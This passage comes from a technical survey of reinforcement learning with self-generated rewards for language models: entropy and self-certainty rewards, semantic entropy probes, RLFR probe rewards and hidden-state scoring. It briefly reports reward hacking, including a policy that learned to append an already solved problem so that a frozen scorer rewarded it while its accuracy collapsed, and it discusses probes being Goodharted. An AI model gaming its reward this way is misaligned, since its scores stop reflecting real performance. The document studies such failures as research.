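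A short period of certainty training could still reduce the number of test cases needed. Another 40 steps of GRPO with tests, starting from the self-certainty model at step 50, reached 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the start. Starting from step 105 reached only 12.0%. The damage from token entropy was easier to reverse, as GRPO with tests reached 15.1% from step 50 and 14.8% from step 105.

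### Why larger training sets can make collapse worse

Majority-vote training collapsed only on the larger problem sets that He and colleagues tried. Jin and colleagues saw a similar tendency when they trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, where responses did not shorten sharply until around step 70, later than on the full training set.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for collapse under majority voting. Some parameters mainly affect one problem, while others shift the answers to all problems at once, for example towards a particular format or number. With *N* problems, the parameters for one problem receive about 1/*N* of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive signal from every problem. As *N* grows, the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer to each problem, so a shared bias has more time to grow. In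 a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

The theory doesn't cover token entropy, but it seems plausible that the same mechanism applies. Repetition lowers average entropy on almost any question, so every question can push the shared parameters in the same direction.

### Predicting errors before and after training

Token entropy may predict errors well in a fixed model but stop doing so once training lowers the entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the correlation between low entropy and accuracy in a fixed model on three datasets. The correlation was positive for most ways of choosing which tokens to include. It was much stronger near the end of the response than at the beginning, but weak for the tokens of the final answer.

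The reasoning may already have determined the answer by then, so the policy gives that answer a high probability whether or not the reasoning is sound. Similarly, *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that the probability of a reference answer, when used as a reward, becomes worse at separating good reasoning from bad as the reasoning gets longer.

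Jin and colleagues sampled eight solutions per LiveCodeBench problem from the trained models at step 105 and compared the certainty of correct and incorrect solutions using the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Certainty training raised the certainty scores of both groups, and the two groups overlapped more than in the model trained on tests with GRPO. Certainty was therefore a worse guide to correctness after certainty training than after GRPO, but not necessarily worse than before training, since GRPO may have improved it.

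Zhao and colleagues found the opposite of the code study's result. On MATH500, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers better in the model trained with Intuitor than in the one trained with GRPO. The two experiments differ in subject, model and rollout count, and Intuitor used a KL penalty, so we can't tell which difference matters. But Intuitor's result shows that a certainty score can stay informative when it is used as a reward.

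Scoring rollouts with a frozen copy of the initial model didn't solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with self-certainty, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, and its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. Unlike a score computed before training, a frozen scorer's output still depends on the text the policy writes.

Even if entropy correlates well with correctness on average, using it as a reward may not help with a particular question. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using trajectory entropy as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct on only 3 problems. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually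 correct.

Token entropy can also become misleading when it isn't the reward. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens during training with a correctness reward. Entropy started at about 1.6 for both correct and incorrect rollouts and ended lower for the incorrect ones. Adding a reward for low entropy at those tokens late in such a run would favour the incorrect rollouts.

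*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that falling entropy can mean fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of alternative correct solutions. The fall alone doesn't show which of these is happening. A trainer could use a small set of labelled questions to check whether correct rollouts still have lower entropy than incorrect ones for the same question, and stop when they don't.

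## Semantic entropy probes

A semantic entropy probe is a linear classifier that uses one of a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answers to a question would differ in meaning, without sampling them. Like token entropy, it takes almost no extra computation, but it targets only uncertainty about meaning, while token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes* to detect wrong answers from models that had already been trained. They estimate that computing semantic entropy itself takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer, because it requires 5 to 10 samples per question.

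### Training the probe

The method has four steps:

1. For each training question, generate one answer by always picking the most probable token, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, cluster them with entailment checks and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Choose a threshold γ and label each question as high or low entropy.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved hidden state.

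The finished probe computes

$$P(\text{high entropy}\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h_p^{\ell}(x)+b\big),$$

where $h_p^{\ell}(x)$ is the hidden state for question *x* at layer ℓ and token position *p*, *w* and *b* are the fitted weights, and σ is the logistic function. The labels come from the model's own answers, so training needs no answer key.

The threshold is the one that makes each group's entropies as similar as possible:

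$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\Big[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\Big],$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of question *j* and the bars mark group averages. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61, 2.03 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.50 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.37. Moving it one question down or up gives 1.94 or 1.50, so the best split is three and three. Splitting at the median worked almost as well in the experiments.

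Training the probe on a yes-or-no label reduces the harm from biased entropy estimates when samples are few, because an estimate that is somewhat too low often stays on the same side of the threshold. However, the probe then outputs the probability that entropy is high rather than the entropy itself, so a method like EMPO, which keeps questions whose entropy falls between two thresholds, would need two probes or a regression.

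Kossen and colleagues tested probes at every layer and at two token positions: the last token of the prompt, before the model generates its answer, and the last token of the finished answer. For short answers, later layers generally predicted entropy best. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly encode the next word.

In the main comparisons, each probe used the joined hidden states of five neighbouring layers, such as layers 28 to 32 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe had 20,480 weights, but it was trained on only 2,000 questions. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, limits how much such a probe can memorize.

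### Accuracy in 2024

The experiments used Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini for short answers, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B for full sentences. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open, without supporting passages.

Using the hidden state at the end of a short answer, the probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The AUROC was only slightly lower using the hidden state from before the answer, so the model's internal state after reading a question already indicates whether its answers will vary.

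Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe tracked entropy itself or something correlated with it. They added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, which reduced Llama 2 7B's average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions, mostly around 0.9 without the passages, also fell, even though its training data contained no such passages.

The high AUROC for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ is less convincing. BioASQ includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe scored well just by recognizing these questions.

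The main baseline for detecting wrong answers was a *correctness probe*, the same kind of classifier but trained on whether each answer was right. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two probes performed about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe.

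The entropy probe did better than the other probe on unfamiliar datasets. When Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, the entropy probe led by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.077 for Llama 2 7B. Its smallest lead in any setting was 0.022. Neither probe matched full semantic entropy, which needs no training data and so doesn't get worse when the dataset changes.

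They suggest two reasons for the entropy probe's lead. First, entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states may encode it more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. Probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports this explanation. Second, a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is weak at in one dataset, and that knowledge may not apply to another. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

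### Replications on newer models

The closest replication is by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ten samples per question and the token position before the answer. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, of which 700 were for training and 150 for testing. The average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers were:

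| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

Replacing the samples with an entropy probe lowered average AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. The loss varied widely between models. On TriviaQA, it was 0.16 for Llama 3.2 3B and almost nothing for Gemma 3 4B. With 150 test questions, a single AUROC typically has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results. A larger training set might have narrowed the gap; Kossen and colleagues trained on nearly three times as many questions.

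The combined score, a logistic regression on both signals, nearly matched full semantic entropy on TriviaQA without sampling at test time. However, training it requires an answer key, so it loses one of the entropy probe's main advantages.

Part of the entropy probe's weakness comes from its target. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many questions had an entropy of exactly zero, including some that the model answered correctly and others that it consistently got wrong. Even a perfect entropy probe would label all of them as low entropy. The correctness probe could separate some of them, and its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for full semantic entropy.

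Phillips and colleagues tested only on familiar datasets, where the entropy probe also had no clear advantage in the 2024 results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, tested unfamiliar datasets too, and their results differed from those of Kossen and colleagues. They compared their own detector with an entropy probe and with SAPLMA, an earlier correctness probe that uses a small neural network. On familiar data, across three models and four datasets, SAPLMA averaged an AUROC of 0.76 and the entropy probe 0.69. On unfamiliar datasets, SAPLMA's score fell by an average of 10.2% and the entropy probe's by 11.7%.

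Those two drops differ only slightly, and SAPLMA isn't the linear correctness probe used in the original comparison. But the result provides no evidence that predicting entropy makes a probe more robust, so the 2024 finding is best treated as unsettled.

Correctness probes also vary widely in performance. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its main results include a method labelled as a semantic entropy probe, but this probe was trained on correctness labels, so the results don't show how well it would predict entropy. On question answering, the probe's average AUROC was 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.65 for Qwen3 8B. SAPLMA, trained on the same kind of labels, scored 0.81 for both, so the choice of classifier can apparently matter as much as the choice of model.

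### Probes that recognize the task

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem in how researchers test these detectors. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarize texts or turn structured data into prose, and human annotators mark claims that the supplied material doesn't support. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text responses contained such claims, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summarization.

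A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with a published 0.714 for a semantic entropy probe on the same data. Data-to-text prompts contain a recognizable data format, and a linear probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly. A detector can therefore get a respectable score on the pooled data by recognizing the task, even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect responses within any task.

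Hidden-state detectors can fail on datasets they weren't trained on. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's hidden states to detect unsupported responses. Its AUROC was 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51, close to chance, on SQuAD, which it wasn't trained on. SAPLMA, another hidden-state detector, fell from 0.75 to 0.55. They didn't include the entropy probe in this test, so the result weakens the general case for hidden-state detectors but doesn't directly contradict Kossen and colleagues.

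Such cues do not help in GRPO either, because GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question. None of these studies reports an AUROC for that comparison.

### The cost of a reading

A probe on a single layer multiplies a few thousand numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report that their probe takes under 0.5 milliseconds per response. The forward pass that supplies the hidden states takes between 60 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 198 milliseconds for a 14-billion-parameter one on an A100 GPU. They say sampling-based detection takes seconds per query.

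A Grounding Probe needs a separate forward pass because it classifies the hidden states of a second model, called the observer, instead of those of the model that wrote the response. The observer processes the source passages, the question and the finished response. One probe can therefore assess responses from any model, including closed ones. It was trained on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses and predicts whether a response contains unsupported claims, not whether the model's answers would disagree with each other.

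With four observers, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.879 to 0.894. Some of this again comes from differences between tasks, since the best observer's AUROC drops from 0.894 to 0.859 when the three tasks are scored separately and then averaged.

Scoring 1,024 rollouts one at a time with the smallest observer would take about a minute per training step on one A100, though batching would shorten this. A probe on the policy's own hidden states needs no extra forward pass, because GRPO already runs the policy over every finished rollout to compute log-probabilities. The trainer only has to save the relevant hidden states while it does this.

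*Grounding Probes* also reports that averaging the hidden states over all the response tokens, at a middle layer, gave a cross-validated AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80. Reading only the last token of the response gave 0.63 to 0.70, and reading only the last token before the response gave 0.52. The last result is expected because RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, and a probe that reads only a token before the response can't distinguish between them. These single-token positions may still work better for entropy, which is a property of the question rather than of a single response.

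The probe overfit severely when it used the full hidden state with default regularization. For the largest observer, its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the hidden state to 512 components raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and stronger regularization worked about as well. Kossen and colleagues used default regularization with more weights and fewer examples, so their probes might also have benefited from fewer components or stronger regularization.

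### When the labels pay for themselves

A reading is cheap only after someone has paid for the training labels. The break-even figures below are the author's own arithmetic.

Labelling 2,000 questions with 10 samples each takes 20,000 generations. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of an answer, and generating those answers takes another 2,000. The probe saves computation only if it replaces more generations than that. A deployed detector that would otherwise sample ten answers per question saves ten generations each time, so it offsets the 20,000 labelling generations after 2,000 questions. If labelling and detection use the same number of samples per question, that number cancels out, and the probe has to score more questions than it was trained on.

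Li and colleagues measured the processing time before that point. With Llama 3.2 3B, 100 examples took 444 seconds with semantic entropy and 453 with a probe trained to predict it, because both needed five extra answers per example. Once those answers existed, scoring an example took 74 milliseconds with semantic entropy and 0.9 with the probe.

With GRPO, a probe replaces only the entailment checks, because the algorithm generates a group of rollouts with or without a probe. The table uses the earlier budget of 128 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, with entailment checks on the short final answers of every pair of rollouts.

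| | 20-token answers | 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 20,000 labelling samples | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ operations | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| Checking them for equivalence | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Checks saved per training step | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Steps to break even | 32 | 387 |

If greedy clustering is used and all the answers agree, a probe saves fewer checks and takes 49 steps to break even for short answers and nearly 1,500 for long ones. Most of the published runs discussed so far lasted between about 100 and 1,000 steps. A probe could therefore save computation on short factual answers but probably not on long reasoning, where the checks add little computation.

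The calculation also assumes that one probe works for the whole run. But reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, which changes its hidden states and entropy. Rathmayr and colleagues found that running the observer at a different numerical precision than in fitting could lower AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, so even small changes in the hidden states may matter. If the probe needed new labels every 100 steps, it would still save about two-thirds of the compute used for checking short answers, but for long answers the labeling would always use more compute than the probe saved.

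A trainer could label the probe's training data using rollouts from the run itself instead of generating separate samples. Sixteen steps of 128 questions provide 2,048 labelled questions, with eight answers each instead of ten. A method that rewards semantic entropy already has to cluster the answers to each question, so the labels would require no extra computation. The policy would change somewhat during those 16 steps, but clustering the answers to a few new questions at each step could provide labels for updating the probe and show when its accuracy falls.

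### What a probe can contribute to GRPO

A probe reading taken before the answer is the same for every rollout in a group, because the rollouts share a prompt and have not yet diverged. Adding the reading to the reward has no effect, since GRPO subtracts the group average. The reading could still scale the advantages, as semantic entropy does in SEED-GRPO, but the probe would save only the computation used for clustering.

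The early reading is more useful for deciding which questions to generate a group of rollouts for. EMPO generates a full group even for the questions it then excludes, and a probe could reject some of those after the policy has processed only the prompt. With eight rollouts per question, skipping 2,500 questions would save 20,000 generations, as many as were needed to produce the labels. The probe might also reject some useful questions, which could be detected only by occasionally sampling answers to rejected questions.

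Reading the hidden state at the end of each rollout does give different scores within a group, but it isn't clear what the differences would mean. Kossen and colleagues' training data has one answer per question, labelled with the entropy of the whole question, so the probe isn't trained to distinguish a common answer from a rare one. A perfectly accurate probe would give every rollout in the group the same score, and the advantages would be zero. Any differences would therefore be errors in predicting the label. These errors might correlate with correctness, but GRPO would reinforce them even if they didn't.

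A correctness probe doesn't have this problem in principle, because two answers to the same question can have different labels. Training the probe on several rollouts per question would teach it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question, which is the distinction GRPO needs. The probe requires an answer key or some other source of labels, and if the key covers all the training questions, the trainer can compute the reward from the key without the probe.

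No published training run appears to use a semantic entropy probe as its reward. The evidence for these probes comes from detecting errors in fixed models, so it doesn't show how they behave once a policy is trained to change their readings. RLFR, covered in the next section, does train a policy against probes.

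## Probes as the reward in RLFR

Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) trains a policy on scores from probes that predict correctness rather than semantic entropy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used it to reduce hallucinations (false or invented claims) in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

Grading the policy's long responses takes a lot of work, because they contain about 65 checkable claims on average and checking a claim usually takes a web search. RLFR uses a larger model to check the claims once, then trains probes to predict its verdicts.

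### From a flagged claim to a reward

Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a detailed answer to a factual prompt, for example about a court case or a virus.
2. A localization probe finds the claims by predicting, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it.
3. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. RLFR flags claims that score 0.7 or more.
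4. In a separate prompt, the policy sees a flagged claim and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that does so. RLFR samples 32 of these passages per claim.
5. A correction probe or a retraction probe scores each passage, depending on the policy's choice.

The 32 passages are the rollouts and form one group, as in GRPO. The reward probes run on the passages themselves, so rollouts in the same group can get different scores. The probes are small attention networks that combine hidden states from several tokens, so they are more complex than the linear probes in the previous section.

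A frozen copy of the original model first checks each passage's wording. Unreadable or badly formatted passages get −0.2. Vague passages get 0, as do those that don't carry out the chosen action. The rest get

$$R_{\text{correct}}=\mathrm{clip}(p_c,\,0.1,\,0.95),\qquad R_{\text{retract}}=0.65\;\mathrm{clip}(p_r-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95),$$

where $p_c$ is the estimated probability that a correction fixes the error, and $p_r$ is the estimated probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim. A correction that is not specific enough can earn at most 0.65. The handicap λ starts at 0 and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid corrections and retractions.

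With λ = 0.1, a retraction with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.46, so a correction earns more if its probability is above 0.46. Without some handicap on retractions, the policy might learn only to retract claims, which is easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, the policy properly retracted 50% of the correctly flagged claims and corrected under 3%. By step 96, it retracted 21% and corrected 10%.

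During training, the probes read the hidden states of the frozen copy as it processes the policy's text. This takes an extra forward pass, which by the usual rule of thumb needs a third as many operations as a gradient update on the same text. It also requires storing a second set of weights, about 24 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. RLFR's KL penalty already needs a reference model, which is initially identical to the frozen copy, so one pass could serve both the probes and the penalty. After 192 steps, RLFR replaces the reference model with the current policy, and the probes and the penalty then need separate passes.

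### Labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, produced the labels using web search. Prasad and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts. Gemini extracted nearly 5 million claims from them and checked each claim twice, in batches of ten. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as unverifiable. Gemini labelled 23% of the claims unsupported.

The original model then responded to each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims. It maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded about 659,000 of the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. These grades became the training labels for the two reward probes.

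### What the cost figures include

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost $344,064 with Gemini, about 90 times as much. Each step used 32,768 rollouts.

The Gemini figure covers only search fees, at $35 per thousand requests and one request per rollout. The true cost would have been higher, because the figure excludes fees for Gemini's input and output text and assumes that every graded rollout is used, whereas RLFR discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

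The probe figure is based on the logged time spent collecting rewards, 12.43 hours on 128 H200 GPUs, priced at $2.40 per GPU-hour. This comes to 0.58 GPU-seconds per rollout, over a thousand times as long as Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe takes. Most of the time probably goes to the frozen copy's forward pass and its checks of the wording. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500, which doesn't match the paper's figure.

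Neither of the paper's figures includes label collection or probe training. Pricing the label requests at the same 3.5 cents each gives:

| Item | Requests to Gemini | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grading 300 steps of rollouts with Gemini | 9,830,000 | $344,000 |
| Scoring the same rollouts with probes | 0 | $3,800 |
| Labels for the claims | 995,000 | $35,000 |
| Labels for the corrections and retractions | 659,000 | $23,000 |

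The label costs are rough estimates, because checking a batch of ten claims may take several searches, but the labels probably cost about 15 times as much as the probe rewards. Training with Gemini as the grader would still require some way to flag claims, so the cost of the claim labels should be included in both totals. The totals are then about $62,000 with probes and $379,000 with Gemini, a ratio of 6 instead of 90.

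The reward probes still make up for their labeling effort quickly, since their 659,000 labels match the number of rollouts in only 20 steps. A shorter run with a more typical batch would benefit less, because at 1,024 rollouts per step, it would take 644 steps to grade that many rollouts.

### Compared with semantic entropy

The 90-fold saving is relative to a judge that searches the web. It doesn't show how much RLFR saves compared with semantic entropy, which Prasad and colleagues didn't test.

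Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who created the LongFact++ prompt set used in RLFR, compared probes with semantic entropy in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained linear probes to detect invented names, dates and other details. To compute semantic entropy for a detail, they cut the response just before it, sampled ten continuations and clustered them by meaning. A response with 65 claims would take 650 continuations. At 20 tokens each, that would be 13,000 tokens, more than three times the maximum length of an RLFR response.

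The AUROCs were:

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.948 | 0.810 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

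The probe was much better on long answers, though the labels may inflate its advantage. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label the long answers for both training and testing, so a probe could score higher by learning the labeller's mistakes. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. On TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels came from known answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe performed about as well as semantic entropy.

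Short-answer labels are a poor substitute for expensive long-answer labels. On long answers, a probe trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers.

### How much hallucination fell

RLFR's classification probe had a validation AUROC of 0.94. In use, with corrections inserted into the answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations (precision 0.85), but it missed 44% of all hallucinations (recall 0.56). In the validation test, Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. In use, the localization probe had to find the claims, and the probes read the trained policy's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's.

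Prasad and colleagues evaluated the trained policy on 999 held-out prompts, again with Gemini as the grader. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It inserts each correction or retraction into the answer right after the flagged claim, and the policy continues writing from there. Averaging their results over three random seeds gives:

| Stage | Hallucinations per response | Share of the 58% reduction |
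|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The policy alone therefore improved by only 10%. The reward never scored the initial answers, so this gain is a side effect of learning to handle flagged claims.

The largest gain comes from inserting the corrections, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. Part of this gain needs no training. Goodfire reports that inserting corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by 24.9%. Answers with inserted corrections contained 7% fewer claims, but this explains little of the improvement, because the share of claims that were hallucinations also fell from 28% to 16%.

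In the last row, the policy resolved 3.1 of the remaining hallucinations per response but also corrected or retracted 0.9 claims that had been right. Before training, the model maintained 38% of the correct claims that the probe flagged. That fell to almost none after training, probably because the published reward rules give no credit for maintaining a claim.

Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on the labelled corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning. The number of training steps suggests that they used only the successful ones. Applying their formula to the published results gives these overall reductions:

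| System | Corrections inserted | Corrections recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes | 31% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned on labelled examples (one seed) | 39% | 10% |
| RLFR, one passage per flagged claim | 57% | 31% |
| RLFR, best of 32 passages | 58% | 33% |

Reinforcement learning adds 26 points over using the probes with the original model, and it works clearly better than fine-tuning on the same labels. Sampling 32 passages per claim after training adds only one or two points, so a deployed system could skip it.

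The grader is a weakness in all these results. Gemini labelled the training data and also judged the trained policy, so the evaluation could reward the same mistakes that the probes learned. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand but don't report an error rate.

### Side effects and probe reliability

On its own, RLFR's policy averaged 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't reduce hallucinations just by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison judged by Gemini, the trained policy's answers won 50.9% of the time.

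On ten standard benchmarks, most scores changed by a point or less. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 69.2% to 67.2%. The mathematics results are less informative because the original model scored 23.3% on MATH in this evaluation, compared with the 83.8% that Google reports. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction or scoring may explain the gap. If many correct answers went unrecognized, a real decline might not have shown up in the scores.

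Inserted corrections derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the policy was describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* when it wrongly stated that it knew of no such case. For the rest of the answer, it kept describing the case and then retracting what it had written.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's own hidden states. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 passages for each flagged claim. The chosen passages resolved 55.3% of the correctly flagged claims when the probes ran on the policy's hidden states and 55.5% when they ran on the frozen copy's. A deployed system therefore doesn't seem to need the frozen copy.

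However, the test is not very sensitive. A single passage from the trained policy already resolved 52.2% of these claims, so a probe that had become useless for choosing passages would have lowered the result by only about three points. In their limitations section, Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that training on a probe may make it less reliable. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that rewards read from a model's internal features failed to improve task success.

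### Choosing among answers

Probes can also improve answers without reinforcement learning, by picking the best of several samples. With the original Gemma model, a single passage resolved 17% of the correctly flagged claims. Choosing among 256 passages with the reward probes raised this to 34%, while choosing by the model's own grades from 1 to 10 raised it only to 22%. The model's hidden states thus held information about the quality of a passage that its written grades didn't reflect.

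Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, compared hidden-state scores with full reward models, which are language models trained to grade answers. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from every layer at each token *t*. One linear function of this vector gives a token score $r_t$, and another, passed through a logistic function, gives a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

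$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, −1 and 1 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the answer's score is the weighted average, 1.47, while an unweighted average would be 0.67. SWIFT learns the weights from answers labelled right or wrong, using eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions per dataset.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. The six ready-made reward models in the comparison have 7 to 13 billion. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned one of these, the 7-billion-parameter EurusRM, on SWIFT's training data. The accuracies below are averages over three policies and over choosing from 4, 16 or 64 solutions:

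| Dataset | Best ready-made reward model | Fine-tuned EurusRM | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

The fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison, because SWIFT trained on questions from each dataset and on solutions by the same policy. SWIFT still did better on all five datasets, although its lead on GSM8K is small enough to be due to chance. The main results don't include majority voting, which needs no labels or reward model and would have been a useful baseline.

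Scoring a token with SWIFT takes about one 26,000th of the operations that a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs, assuming that the policy's hidden states are already available, as they are in GRPO. Saving the hidden states from every layer would take about 270 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer at 16-bit precision, but SWIFT can update its weighted average token by token instead. SWIFT also works with fewer layers, averaging 74.5% accuracy on the three mathematics datasets with four of Llama's layers, compared with 74.6% with all of them.

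These results, unlike the usual AUROC figures, compare answers to the same question, as GRPO does. They show that hidden states can help with that comparison. But Guo and colleagues used SWIFT only to choose answers from fixed models, so its accuracy could change if a policy trained on its scores. Using SWIFT also requires fitting it separately for each policy.

### Aligning the hidden states of correct rollouts

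Hidden-Align, which Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Right Makes Might*, uses hidden states during training without fitting a probe. It takes the last-layer hidden state just before each rollout writes its boxed final answer. Training then encourages these states to be similar across the correct rollouts for a question. Strictly speaking, this is an extra term in the training loss and not a reward:

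$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAPO}}+0.001\,(1-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of correct rollouts and DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The term applies only when at least two rollouts are correct, so it needs an answer key.

Compared with DAPO alone, Hidden-Align raised average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks from 37.4% to 41.2% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.0% to 58.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 60.3% to 65.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gain depended heavily on the settings. On four of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 7.9 points with a weight of 0.001, but only 2.0 with half that weight, and it lost 1.3 with five times that weight. Pushing all the rollouts' hidden states apart, which is nearly the opposite of what Hidden-Align does, also raised accuracy by 3.5 points, so some of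 the improvement may come from variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues say the method has zero overhead but report no timings. Their procedure first runs the policy over every rollout to collect the hidden states, then runs it again on the correct rollouts to compute gradients. The overhead would be close to zero only if the trainer combined these passes with ones the training step already makes.
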